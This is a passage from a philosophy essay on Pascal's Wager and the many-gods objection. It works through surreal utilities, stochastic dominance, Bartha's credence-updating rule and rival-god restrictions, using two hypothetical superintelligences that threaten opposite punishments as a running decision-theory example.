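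This conclusion doesn't depend on surreal numbers. Chen and Rubio say their analysis is very similar to one Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober gave in 1994, which used a large finite reward. The two approaches differ on how a person should trade salvation against worldly goods. Chen and Rubio imagine Theresa, whose credence is 0.6 that Odin is the true god and 0.4 that Ra is. Each offers an afterlife worth ω, so she chooses Odin. Odin's expected utility exceeds Ra's by 0.2ω, which is more than any finite amount, so no sum of money could persuade her to switch, even though each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. If salvation were worth a finite number n, the difference would be 0.2n, and the followers of Ra could win her over with any sum worth more than that.

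Chen and Rubio acknowledge that a finite bribe could be enough to change Theresa's mind if her credence in Odin exceeded her credence in Ra by only an infinitesimal amount. If the difference were 1/ω, for instance, the gap between the two religions would be worth exactly 1, and any bribe above 1 should persuade her to switch.

### How large the difference has to be

For A and B, a finite stake gives an exact threshold. The expected utilities are:

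- helping: −c − qH
- not helping: −pH

Helping is better when −c − qH is greater than −pH. Adding pH and c to both sides turns this into:

(p − q) × H > c

Dividing by H shows that the credence p must exceed the credence q by more than c/H. Duncan derives a similar condition for his gods. Christianity beats non-theism when credence in the Christian-favouring god exceeds credence in the sceptic-favouring god by more than a certain fraction. The numerator combines the worldly gains and losses of the two ways of life, and the denominator is the value of salvation. Because that value is arbitrarily large, the fraction is practically zero, and Duncan concludes that for practical purposes the better choice is the way of life favoured by the more probable god.

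If H is a trillion and c is 100, then c/H is one in ten billion, and any larger advantage for A makes helping the better act. The table gives the expected utilities for three pairs of credences, each only a few in a million.

| | p = 0.000003, q = 0.000002 | p = 0.000002, q = 0.000003 | p = q = 0.000002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to build A | −2,000,100 | −3,000,100 | −2,000,100 |
| Do not help | −3,000,000 | −2,000,000 | −2,000,000 |

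In the first column, A is more likely than B by one in a million, and helping is better by 999,900. Swapping the credences makes not helping better by 1,000,100. In both columns, the person is almost certain that neither agent will ever exist, yet a difference of one in a million between the credences determines what they should do.

If the credences are exactly equal, the two threats cancel, and not helping is better by 100, the ordinary cost of helping. This is true even if p and q are both 0.4, because the condition depends only on the difference between them. Someone who is convinced that one of the two agents will exist, but can't say which is more likely, has the same reason to get on with ordinary life as someone who finds both almost incredible.

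Because helping has a cost, it can be the worse choice even when A is more likely than B. Suppose p is one in a hundred billion, q is a hundred times smaller, H is a trillion, and helping costs 100. Then (p − q) × H is only 9.9, so helping isn't worth the cost even though A is a hundred times more likely than B. With the smaller figures used earlier, H of 1,000,000 and c of 1, credences of 0.000003 and 0.000002 produce a tie, at −3 for each act.

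Increasing H lowers the threshold. If H were 10²⁰ and c still 100, an advantage of just over one in 10¹⁸ would be enough to justify helping. Vast stakes made precise credences unnecessary in the canonical wager, but with opposed agents, larger stakes mean that smaller differences in credence can reverse the decision.

If H is the infinite surreal number ω, helping is better by (p − q)ω − c. When p exceeds q by any positive real amount, this difference is positive and infinite, whatever the finite cost c. When q exceeds p by such an amount, not helping is infinitely better. When p and q are equal, the ω term disappears, and the person should not help, which saves c. Surreal utilities therefore let a finite cost break the tie between equally likely infinite punishments, which the standard rules for infinity do not allow.

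### A weaker principle

All these repairs weigh values by probabilities in some way. Stochastic dominance is a more modest principle that compares two acts by their chances of reaching each level of value. One act stochastically dominates another if its chance is at least as high for every level and higher for some level.

Tarsney (2019) illustrates stochastic dominance in *Exceeding Expectations* with a fair coin and two tickets. The Heads ticket pays one dollar on heads, the Tails ticket pays two dollars on tails, and otherwise they pay nothing. Both tickets give a one-half chance of at least one dollar, but only the Tails ticket gives a chance of two. The Tails ticket therefore stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, even though it pays less if the coin lands heads.

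Almost all decision theorists agree that choosing a dominated act is irrational. Whatever amount the dominated act might turn out to be worth, the act that dominates it is at least as likely to turn out that well. Tarsney also makes the much more controversial claim that this is the only requirement, so any act that no alternative dominates is permissible.

Because the principle doesn't involve adding up utilities, it can rank infinite prospects. SAFE BET dominates LONG SHOT whatever the prize. In Tarsney's "Angry God" case, the first act brings infinite punishment with probability 0.09, a life worth 9 with probability 0.9, and an infinite reward with probability 0.01. The second act swaps the probabilities of punishment and reward. Both expected utilities are undefined, but the second act dominates because it gives a 0.09 chance of the infinite reward, compared with 0.01 for the first act,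 and a 0.99 chance of an outcome worth at least 9, compared with 0.91 for the first.

For the two superintelligences, the chances of reaching each level of value are as follows.

| Chance of an outcome worth at least | Help to build A | Do not help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| −c | 1 − q | 1 − p |
| −H | 1 − q | 1 |
| −H − c | 1 | 1 |

If p ≤ q, then 1 − p ≥ 1 − q. Not helping is then at least as good as helping in every row and better in the first, so it dominates, and the person must not help. This holds for credences of 0.000002 and 0.000003, for equal credences, and even if H is infinite and the expected utilities tie at −∞.

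If p is greater than q, the second row favours helping, because the helper is more likely to lose no more than c. The first and third rows still favour not helping, so neither act dominates and both are permissible. For example, if p is 0.000003 and q is 0.000002, a person may help or not, whether H is a trillion or infinite.

So Duncan was too quick to assume that any method that explains the choice of SAFE BET would carry over to opposed gods. The two lottery tickets are free and offer the same prize, so they differ only in their chances of winning. Helping and not helping also differ in their effects on ordinary life, and helping doesn't dominate if it makes that life even slightly worse. In the Angry God case, the second act would also stop dominating if it led to an ordinary life worth 8 instead of 9, because its chance of a life worth at least 9 would fall from 0.99 to 0.09.

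Stochastic dominance alone permits too much. Suppose p is 0.9, q is one in a million, H is a trillion and c is 1. A person could avoid a 90 per cent chance of an enormous punishment by making a trivial sacrifice, yet stochastic dominance allows them to refuse. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with a theory that leaves acts unranked whenever neither dominates. He would keep dominance as a backup for cases in which expected values fail. For A and B, that would mean using the threshold formula when H is finite and stochastic dominance when H is infinite. In the infinite case, dominance would forbid helping if A is no more likely than B, and would allow either choice if A is more likely.

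### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney answers that nobody faces these choices in isolation. How well things turn out also depends on many things that the choice doesn't affect and that people are very unsure about. He calls this background uncertainty and shows that it can make one act dominate another when it otherwise would not.

Tarsney's example is Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, who makes one choice in his life. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a one in ten chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. Neither option dominates, and Tarsney thinks Methuselah may reasonably choose either. Now suppose that after the choice a magic box will produce a random number, positive or negative and often in the tens of thousands, and add that many happy or unhappy years to the total. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, since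 the box may cancel them out. The gamble now gives him a better chance of getting at least 100 happy years, or at least any other total he might care about, so it dominates and he should take it.

The same mechanism works for A and B. For any level of total value the person hopes to reach, the cost of helping prevents them from reaching it only if everything else leaves them less than c above it, which is a narrow band. The punishment can prevent it over a band as wide as H. If the person is very uncertain about the background, the chance of landing in the narrow band is tiny. A slightly better chance of escaping the punishment can then outweigh that risk at every level, so that helping dominates.

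This requires that the probability of background totals not fall too quickly as they become more extreme. Tarsney thinks people's actual uncertainty about the value of the universe easily meets this condition. The background totals must also have a large enough spread, which he measures roughly by the width of the shortest range that has a 50 per cent chance of containing the total. If the spread is much larger than c and much smaller than H, helping comes to dominate when p − q exceeds roughly c divided by the spread.

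| Spread of the background | Advantage in credence that A needs, if c = 100 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 10 million |

With p at 0.000003 and q at 0.000002, the advantage is one in a million. The person must therefore help if the spread is a billion, and may help or not if it is ten million or less. The size of the spread depends partly on what the person cares about. Tarsney considers a billion happy lives a conservative figure for uncertainty about the total value in the universe. Someone who cares only about their own fate would presumably have a much smaller spread, and so more freedom to ignore A.

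Under expected utility theory, the required advantage was only one in ten billion here, and it kept shrinking as H grew. The new threshold hardly depends on H once H is much larger than the spread, because a punishment of that size already covers nearly the whole range of likely totals. An agent that multiplied such a threat by a million would gain almost nothing. Tarsney gives an example with smaller numbers, in which a gamble causes one death with probability one half and saves more lives with some smaller probability. He assumes the background is 95 per cent likely to lie within 500 lives of its centre.

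| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success needed for higher expected value | Chance of success needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | about 0.252 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | about 0.003 |

The two standards almost agree on the ordinary gamble, but dominance requires a chance about twelve times higher than the other standard does when the gamble relies on a small chance of a large gain.

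The same scheme covers infinite stakes. Tarsney calculates that, with a moderately spread background, a one in a hundred chance of an infinite reward is worth a sacrifice of slightly more than 10 units, and that a person may decline to give up more. The wager can therefore require only a limited sacrifice, whereas the canonical version sets no limit.

Tarsney admits it is counterintuitive that a decision about A should depend on how unsure someone is about the happiness of creatures in distant galaxies. He argues that this is no different in principle from Methuselah's box. His argument is less persuasive to people who think Methuselah should have taken the gamble even without the box, simply because 150 expected years are more than 100. They already have a reason to follow the threshold formula.

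Background uncertainty can create dominance but never remove it. If A is no more likely than B, not helping dominates without background uncertainty, so it still dominates with it, however large H is and however uncertain the person is about the rest of the universe.

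## Can revising one's credences until they settle pick out one agent?

The methods so far take a person's credences as given. The philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed that someone who takes the wager should expect those credences to change, and should judge them by where they end up. He conjectured that the many-gods objection adds no difficulty for a defender of the wager who can already justify four things: a positive credence in deities, infinite utility, a valid form of the argument, and revising beliefs for practical reasons. The conjecture relies on his 2007 method of measuring utility and a rule for changing credences that he added in 2012.

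### Relative utility

The measure is a ratio. In the umbrella example, being dry without the umbrella was worth 10, carrying it 5, and getting wet 0. Taking getting wet as the zero point, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5/10, or 0.5, relative to the best outcome. This means the person is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble with equal chances of being dry without it and getting wet.

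Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) defines the ratio directly from such gambles. U(X, Y; Z) is the utility of X relative to Y, measured from a base point Z, an outcome no better than either. If Y is better than X, U(X, Y; Z) is the probability of Y at which a gamble between Y and Z goes from being worse than X to being better. If X is better than Y, U(X, Y; Z) is 1/U(Y, X; Z).

Now let Y be salvation and let X and Z be ordinary lives, with Z worse than X. Someone with Pascal's preferences would give up X for any nonzero chance of salvation, even if they would get Z otherwise. X therefore has a utility of 0 relative to salvation, and salvation has infinite utility relative to X. When every outcome is measured against the best one, the utilities in the wager's table are all ones and zeros.

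| | God exists (credence p) | God does not exist (credence 1 − p) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | p |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has an expected relative utility of p/2, so it no longer ties with wagering outright. Bartha proves that this kind of calculation is sound for anyone whose preferences satisfy all the standard axioms except continuity, if there are finitely many acts and states. The best act is then among those with the highest expected utility relative to the best outcome.

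The table gives every earthly life the same value, 0, although some are plainly better than others. Bartha answers that the differences reappear when an earthly outcome is the standard of comparison. He also thinks he can meet Hájek's complaint that surreal utilities leave room for something better than salvation. His method never assigns salvation a size, so one can consistently suppose that nothing is better than it.

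But the method assumes the preferences that the canonical wager was supposed to support. Someone who wouldn't give up a comfortable life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of salvation doesn't assign salvation infinite relative utility, and Bartha accepts that the argument doesn't apply to such a person. The argument shows that Pascal's preferences are coherent, but not that everyone should share them.

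When two gods each reward only their own followers, the expected relative utility of wagering for either god equals the credence in that god, so wagering for the more probable one is better. If A and B instead threaten infinite punishments, the base point has to change to the punishment itself. Every outcome without punishment then has a relative utility of 1, because nobody who considers the punishment infinitely bad would risk it to save c.

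| | A exists (credence p) | B exists (credence q) | Neither exists | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to build A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − q |
| Do not help | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − p |

Helping is the better choice when p is greater than q. If they are equal, the two rows tie, because the table no longer includes what a person gives up by helping. Under Bartha's axioms, the person should then choose not to help, because when two gambles carry the same chance of the same punishment, the better gamble is the one with the better outcome if the punishment doesn't come.

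### A rule for changing credences

Under relative utility, the choice between gods depends on the credences a person happens to have. Pascal, however, expected an unbeliever's credence in God to rise with religious practice. Bartha (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, considers a person who still has some doubt after that. They still have a reason to wager, and if they keep wagering, their credences should keep changing until they reach an equilibrium.

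The rule he uses for this comes from Bartha (2012), in *Many gods, many wagers*. Each possibility has a matching wager. The new credence in a possibility is the old one, multiplied by the expected relative utility of its wager and divided by the average:

new credence in possibility i = pᵢ × U(Wᵢ) / Û

Here pᵢ is the old credence in a possibility, U(Wᵢ) is the expected relative utility of wagering on it, and Û is the average of these utilities, weighted by the old credences. A possibility gains credence if its wager does better than average and loses credence if it does worse. The rule resembles the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, in which a type of organism grows as a share of the population when it reproduces more than average. Bartha thinks many other rules of this family would give similar results.

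Suppose a jealous god, who rewards all and only those who wager for it, competes with a god who rewards everybody.

| | Jealous god exists (credence p) | Universal god exists (credence 1 − p) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager on the jealous god | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wager on the universal god | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |

If p, the credence in the jealous god, is 0.5, wagering on the jealous god has an expected relative utility of 1, wagering on the nice god has 0.5, and the average is 0.75. The new credence is 0.5 × 1/0.75, or about 0.667. Applying the rule again gives 0.857 and then 0.977. Followers of the jealous god collect the reward under either god, so the credence rises from any starting point above zero and the nice god loses out, as Bartha observes.

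Suppose there are two jealous gods, each of which rewards only those who wager on it, and the credence in the first is p. Wagering on the first then has an expected relative utility of p, and wagering on the second has 1 − p. Multiplying each god's credence by the corresponding utility and normalizing gives a new credence in the first of p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). A starting credence of 0.5 stays the same, but one of 0.51 rises with every round.

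| Times the rule has been applied | Jealous god against universal god | Two jealous gods, starting at 0.5 | Two jealous gods, starting at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.5 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.5 | 0.579 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 0.782 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 0.994 |

A set of credences is an equilibrium if the rule leaves it unchanged. The equilibrium is stable if repeated use of the rule restores it after any small change. Equal credences in two jealous gods are an unstable equilibrium. Certainty in either god is stable, since the rule raises a credence of 0.99 to 0.9999 in one step. Bartha requires a person's credences in a problem of this kind to be a stable equilibrium.

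This requirement rules out the universal god, but it can't choose between two jealous ones. A person whose initial credence in the first god is 0.51 ends up certain of that god, while someone who starts at 0.49 ends up certain of the second. If A and B are the only possibilities, they are two jealous gods, because each spares exactly the people who do what it wants. The rule turns a slightly higher initial credence in one of them into certainty without giving any reason for the initial difference.

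### More kinds of god

Bartha's claim covers a wider range of gods, which the philosopher Graham Oppy sets out in *Infinity in Pascal’s Wager*.

| Kind of god | Whom it rewards |
|---|---|
| Jealous | All and only those who wager for it |
| Very nice | Everyone |
| Nice | Those who wager for it and for some other gods |
| Very perverse | Everyone except those who wager for it |
| Perverse | Those who wager for some other gods, but not those who wager for it |
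| Indifferent | Nobody |

A stable equilibrium need not favour a jealous god. Suppose the possibilities are a perverse god, a nice god and no god. The nice god rewards its own followers and people who wager on no god, while the perverse god rewards only people who wager on no god. Someone who wagers on no god is therefore rewarded if either god exists.

Oppy's table doesn't quite support his conclusion that certainty that there is no god is the only stable equilibrium here. If each possibility starts at one third, the rule gives credences of 0 to the perverse god, one third to the nice god and two thirds to no god. The credences then stop changing, because the nice god treats both remaining wagers alike. At complete certainty that no god exists, every expected relative utility is 0, so the rule would have to divide by zero. Still, a small or moderate credence that no god exists can grow at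 the expense of credence in both gods, which is unwelcome for a defender of the wager.

Bartha therefore requires an equilibrium to be strongly stable, meaning that it also survives the addition of a new possibility. If someone gives the new possibility a little credence and adjusts the rest slightly, the rule must restore the old credences and return the new one to zero. Atheism fails this test because adding more nice and perverse gods, who reward one another's followers but not people who wager on no god, can draw credence away from it.

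Certainty in a jealous god is strongly stable. While nearly all the credence is on that god, wagering for it has an expected relative utility close to 1, and wagering for a newcomer has one close to 0, because the jealous god gives the newcomer's followers nothing. Oppy examines a table with thirteen possibilities, among them one jealous god, four nice gods, four perverse gods and no god, and agrees that certainty in the jealous god is the only stable equilibrium. But if there are two jealous gods, certainty in either is strongly stable, so the stronger requirement is no more help than the weaker one in deciding between A and B.

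### Cartels and other complications

Bartha was unsure whether other types of deity could also belong to a strongly stable equilibrium. Oppy proposes a type that challenges the requirement of strong stability itself. His jealous cartel is a group of gods, each of whom rewards everyone who wagers on any member of the group and nobody else. For a cartel member, "near enough is good enough", unlike for a lone jealous god, who insists on being the one chosen.

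Oppy considers five gods: a lone jealous god, a cartel of two, a very perverse god and a very nice one. If each starts with a credence of 0.2, the rule works as follows.

| Times the rule has been applied | Lone jealous god | The two cartel gods together | The other two gods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.571 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.772 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.941 | 0.007 |
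| 4 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

The lone god gains credence at first, while the perverse and nice gods are losing it, but then loses it all to the cartel. The cartel prevails because both of its members reward a wager on either one. As long as the cartel starts with more total credence than the lone god, it ends up with all the credence, even if the lone god starts out likelier than any single member. Adding members to the cartel reduces the share of starting credences that lead to the lone god, and this share approaches zero as the number of members grows without limit.

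The cartel nevertheless fails Bartha's test. If a person's credences are split evenly between two cartel gods and then shift to 0.51 and 0.49, the rule leaves them there, since both wagers are equally good. Oppy calls this quasi-stable, because a small disturbance leaves the credences close to their earlier values and still entirely within the same cartel. He sees no reason to demand more, and it is hard to think of one, since a person who wants the reward loses nothing by drifting from one member of the cartel to another.

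He also doesn't recommend joining a cartel. The best cartel would seem to be infinitely large, which would bring back the infinities that relative utility was meant to remove.

A defender could try to exclude such gods. Bartha says that a new possibility must be "in the neighbourhood" of those already under discussion, so not every logical possibility deserves a positive credence. But this restriction already allows a god who rewards everyone except its own followers. Oppy finds it odd to take that god seriously but not a cartel, whose members have much the same motives as an ordinary jealous god.

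Oppy finds it odder still to leave out a god who disapproves of wagering. William James remarked that if we were in the deity's place, we would probably enjoy denying the infinite reward to people who believed because of a calculation. Oppy's version is a god who rewards virtue but not acts that ultimately rest on Pascalian calculation. One earns this god's reward by virtuously refusing to wager, which isn't a wager on any god. The updating rule needs a wager to match each possibility, so Oppy says it doesn't apply. He admits there may be something paradoxical about including this god in a calculation of what to do.

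Oppy's last objection concerns infinitesimal credences, which Bartha excludes partly for simplicity and partly to stay close to Pascal. Oppy thinks that anyone who accepts a utility too large to increase should also accept a credence too small to decrease. On the arithmetic he prefers, half of such a credence equals the whole. So if a person's credence in God is infinitesimal, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering outright, even with relative utilities.

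Bartha's rule is defined only for finitely many possibilities, so a person who takes an infinite collection of gods seriously would need a different rule. Richard Gale imagined one such collection, in which one god rewards believers who step on exactly one pavement crack in their lives, another requires exactly two cracks, and so on without end. Ordinary positive credences can cover all of these gods, for instance 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, which add up to 1. Cargile's collection has one god for each real number, and there are too many real numbers for every god to receive an ordinary positive credence.

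### Should credences follow payoffs?

Even when there is only one god, the updating rule has the strange effect of making a person certain that God exists without any new evidence. In the first table of ones and zeros, wagering for God has an expected relative utility of p, wagering against has 0, and the average weighted by credence is p × p. The new credence in God is p × p divided by p × p, which is 1, so even a person who starts at one in a trillion becomes certain after a single application.

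Bartha's rule draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's work on deliberation, where shifting credences in response to expected utility makes more sense. As Pacuit explains in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, an undecided person calculates the expected utilities of the available acts and becomes more confident of eventually performing the better ones. Those credences are about the person's own choices, and people tend to do what they think best, so learning that an act is better is evidence that they will do it. But learning that A's helpers would fare well if A existed is no evidence that A will exist. Similarly, a homeowner who buys fire insurance because a fire would be ruinous has no reason to think a fire has become more likely.

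An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine defends practical revision against the principle, associated with William Clifford, that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. It appeals to recent work on pragmatic encroachment, the idea that the stakes for a person can affect what they know or may reasonably believe. This work gives little support to the updating rule, under which someone could become certain of a god because of the size of the reward. In the usual examples, high stakes call for more caution. Someone who would lose a great deal by being wrong about a bank's opening hours needs better evidence before relying on them.

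The same essay endorses Elliott Sober's suggestion that Pascal applied practical scrutiny too selectively. Pascal let the stakes influence belief in God but held fixed the theology on which only believers go to heaven. In Sober's own model both can change, and different starting points lead to different end points, including stable atheism and stable belief. So even someone who accepts practical revision can't assume that it will lead to belief in God.

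The rule could instead describe what tends to happen to people who keep practising a religion. That is plausible enough as psychology and fits Pascal's advice about holy water. But a prediction that someone will become convinced isn't a reason to think the conviction correct, and Bartha's conjecture explicitly assumes that revising beliefs on practical grounds can be justified.

The example of the two superintelligences makes the assumption look worse. The rule does not fit the example exactly, because not helping is both what B wants and what a person who believes in neither agent would do. Suppose not helping counts as the wager on both possibilities. With infinite punishments, each round multiplies the credence in A by (1 − q)/Û and the other two credences by (1 − p)/Û. If p starts at 0.000003 and q at 0.000002, the odds on A rise by about one part in a million in the first round. After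 roughly 550,000 rounds, a person who began almost certain that neither agent would ever exist is almost certain that A will. If the starting values are swapped, the credence in A falls toward zero, and the person stays almost certain that neither will exist.

Pascal had a reason to want his belief to grow, since his God rewards belief, but A punishes people for failing to help, whatever they believe. A helper who thinks A has a one-in-a-million chance of existing is therefore as safe from A as one who is certain, and gains nothing by becoming more convinced, except perhaps the motivation to keep helping.

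## Can anyone show that one agent is more likely than its opposite?

Once probabilities matter, someone choosing between opposed agents needs to know which is more likely. They can't learn this from Bartha's updating rule, because it only magnifies any difference already in their credences. Defenders of the wager have therefore looked for reasons to give Pascal's God more credence than his rivals, or to leave the rivals out of the decision table.

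### Tradition and live options

Jordan, who made the ecumenical reply, argues that a person may ignore any god who lacks "the backing of a living tradition". Lawrence Pasternack (2012) sets out Jordan's reasoning in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. Jordan compares invented gods to the chance that a tossed coin will land on its edge, which people properly ignore. Many generations have examined the claims of the old religions, and he counts their judgement as evidence because they were our "epistemic peers". Nobody has examined a god who saves only people who wear purple slippers indoors, so Jordan calls that god maximally implausible.

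Pasternack also defends the wager, but he rejects this argument. Past thinkers can be as able as we are without knowing as much, and many of the beliefs they handed down, such as the belief that demons cause disease, turned out to be false. Thomas Aquinas, for example, may have been as able a thinker as Isaac Newton, but he didn't know the law of inertia, which undermines the argument that motion requires a first mover. By Jordan's test, the first Christians and the first Muslims should also have rejected their own religions, which had no tradition behind them yet. And Pascal addressed the wager to unbelievers, who have no reason to defer to religious tradition.

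Even people who accept the test still face rivals. Paul Saka, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the wager, describes a form of atheistic Buddhism in which only people who clear their minds attain nirvana, so filling one's mind with thoughts of God gets in the way. Buddhism is a living tradition, and in this version of it, following Pascal's advice keeps people from salvation.

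Other defenders say that only a "genuine option", a phrase from William James, belongs in the table. Saka complains that they never define it clearly. If it means a religion that the person could manage to believe, it's hard to see why that matters to whether the religion is true. If it means one that doesn't strike the person as bizarre, the test is hard to tell apart from prejudice. It could also mean a religion with enough evidence behind it, so that people would shortlist religions by evidence and then choose among them by the size of the rewards. Saka asks why anyone should leave out a possibility they admit is real when so much is at stake. This question is awkward for defenders of the wager, who tell unbelievers that high stakes make small probabilities important. Duncan adds that a person with any evidence for a possibility isn't entitled to give it zero credence by declaring it not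 a live option.

James Franklin's *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* makes a better case for live options by looking at how people handle real risks. The safety committee of a nuclear power plant deals with the dangers it has some evidence for, and it doesn't dismiss precautions as pointless because countless other catastrophes are conceivable. Courts convict people even though someone could always invent a story in which the accused is innocent. Franklin argues that a person's credence in a merely invented god likewise can and should stay at zero until someone finds a halfway reasonable argument for that god.

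This deals well with Cargile's number-loving gods. But Franklin accepts that the serious options differ from person to person. For an educated Westerner today, he imagines credences of 0.7 in materialist atheism, 0.1 in the parents' religion, 0.1 in a vague spirituality, 0.01 in the Hindu school of Advaita Vedanta and 0.005 in Mormonism. He thinks a modern version of the wager would tell this person to investigate religions, which is much less than Pascal wanted. He also thinks Pascal misstated the options of his own time. The Jesuits held that good works done with good intentions might be enough for salvation, so even in Paris in 1660 a person who wagered against God had some chance of the infinite reward.

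Franklin's standard doesn't exclude a god who favours sceptics if there is a reasonable argument for one, and Duncan offers such an argument. The standard might exclude both superintelligences, in which case the person should get on with ordinary life. Using it to keep A and drop B would be hard, since nobody has direct evidence of either.

### Simplicity

William Lycan and George Schlesinger appealed to simplicity. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger thought an absolutely perfect God is a simple hypothesis, because perfection implies the other qualities that believers traditionally ascribe to God. A god who wants people to step on exactly one pavement crack needs an extra detail that has nothing to do with perfection.

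Schlesinger also relied on the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything has an explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who accept a version strong enough to support a particular kind of theism are probably theists already, and that everyone else will doubt that the principle makes theism more probable than atheistic Buddhism. According to the encyclopedia, the appeal to simplicity has a similar problem.

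Simplicity also doesn't help us choose between two gods whose demands are opposite and equally easy to state, though it might count against the pavement gods. The idea of perfection doesn't specify who goes to heaven, so "a perfect god who saves believers" is no simpler than "a perfect god who saves people who follow the evidence".

Simplicity looks more useful for comparing A and B. B punishes people for obeying A, so a description of B has to mention A, whereas A can be described without mentioning B. This seems to make B one step more complicated, and so perhaps less likely. But the argument depends on B having no simpler aim that would explain the threat. If B simply wants to be built in A's place, its wish to discourage A's helpers needs no separate explanation.

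### Restricting the hypotheses

Pasternack proposes four constraints on which gods to consider. He looks for constraints that are already part of wagering, so that atheists would have to accept them too.

| What the constraint requires | Gods it excludes |
|---|---|
| Everyone who makes the same choice gets the same result | Tricksters such as the Norse god Loki |
| The result depends on what a person chooses | Gods who save everyone, or torment everyone |
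| Choosing the god doesn't undermine the reasoning that led to the choice | A deceiver who corrupts people's arithmetic |
| Choosing the god is compatible with practical reason | Gods who forbid wagering, or who set petty conditions in an unjust universe |

The first three are fairly harmless. The reply to the many-gods objection depends mostly on the fourth, which is also the most doubtful. Pasternack is right that wagering on a god who forbids wagering is self-defeating, but this shows only that nobody can sensibly bet on that god. The god might still exist, and would then punish people for betting on any other. Similarly, the chance of a police raid on a casino is a reason for a gambler to stay at home, even though the gambler can't bet on the raid. So the decision table needs a column for the possibility that this god exists, even if there's no point in including a row for betting on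 it.

Pasternack tries to exclude gods with petty conditions by borrowing Immanuel Kant's view that practical reason must presuppose a universe in which happiness is ultimately in proportion to moral worth. He acknowledges rival accounts of practical reason. Even on Kant's account, honest doubt isn't obviously as petty a condition as the colour of someone's slippers. Pasternack aims to make critics check each god they invent against the constraints, and doesn't claim to have reduced the list to one god.

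A and B both meet the first three constraints. Each responds predictably, treats the two acts differently and does not interfere with people's reasoning. If Kant's presupposition excludes unjust machines, it excludes both, because each threatens a punishment far out of proportion to the offence.

### Scripture against morality

Duncan offers a modest version of the many-gods objection in place of the ambitious one. It accepts that people should, for practical purposes, side with the more likely god. But Duncan argues that nobody can tell whether the Christian-favouring god or the sceptic-favouring god is more likely.

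Duncan starts with scripture. The New Testament is offered as evidence of a god who saves Christians, while no scripture supports a god who saves sceptics. Duncan thinks this evidence is extremely weak at best. The Gospels are inconsistent in places, and their authors weren't eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events. Other religions also have their own scriptures and miracles. But when the reward is this large, even extremely weak evidence would make Christianity the better bet unless something counted against it.

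Next, Duncan gives a moral reason for thinking that both gods are very unlikely. Each refuses salvation to some people because of beliefs they hold innocently, which a morally perfect being would not do. Philip Quinn had defended such a god by arguing that no finite being deserves an infinite reward, so salvation is always a gift and withholding it from someone is no injustice. Duncan replies by imagining a teacher who hands out Halloween candy that none of her pupils has earned. She would do nothing wrong by giving out none, but she acts wrongly if she gives some to every child except the one with red hair.

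If Duncan is right, a perfect god who excludes people in this way is a contradiction and cannot exist. But his argument might contain a mistake, so he doesn't conclude that credence in such a god should be zero. He compares the case to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, but it hasn't been proved, so nobody should be completely certain of it. Duncan's credence in each of the two gods is at most a small fraction of one per cent.

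Duncan then finds a reason to favour the sceptic's god slightly. The canonical wager is meant for people who don't have enough evidence to believe in God. Those who don't believe are following the evidence, and those who take up Christianity are going beyond it, so a god who saves non-believers would at least be rewarding an intellectual virtue. Duncan doubts that a perfect god would provide too little evidence and then save only the people who respected the lack of it, but he finds it even harder to accept that such a god would save only those who believed anyway.

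Scripture and morality each slightly favour a different god. Duncan concludes that people can't estimate probabilities precisely enough to say that, for example, the Christian-favouring god is ahead by 0.001 per cent. He thinks the only responsible answer is that we don't know which god is more likely, so the wager gives no reason to prefer either way of life.

One objection to this is that non-belief might itself be a vice. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig writes that people reject Christ because they love "darkness rather than light", never for lack of evidence. Duncan finds this implausible, and he points out that it wouldn't rescue the wager even if it were true. He thinks the idea that God saves only Christians makes sense if God has given people sufficient proof, but then nobody needs the wager. The wager is for people who think he hasn't, and if they are right, there is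 nothing wicked about failing to believe.

A defender could also switch to a god who saves all theists, since that is less arbitrary than saving only Christians. Duncan replies that this gives up most of the support from scripture, because sacred texts usually describe a god who favours believers in those texts.

The argument is weakest at its last step, where Duncan says that because both credences are tiny, the difference between them must be tiny too, and that people can't detect differences this small. But people can often rank very small probabilities. They can see, for example, that two tickets in a lottery of ten million are a better bet than one. If both gods have a credence below 0.001, one might still be at 0.0009 and the other at 0.00001. The difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the first god is ninety times as likely as the second, which would settle the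 choice when the reward is as large as the one Duncan describes.

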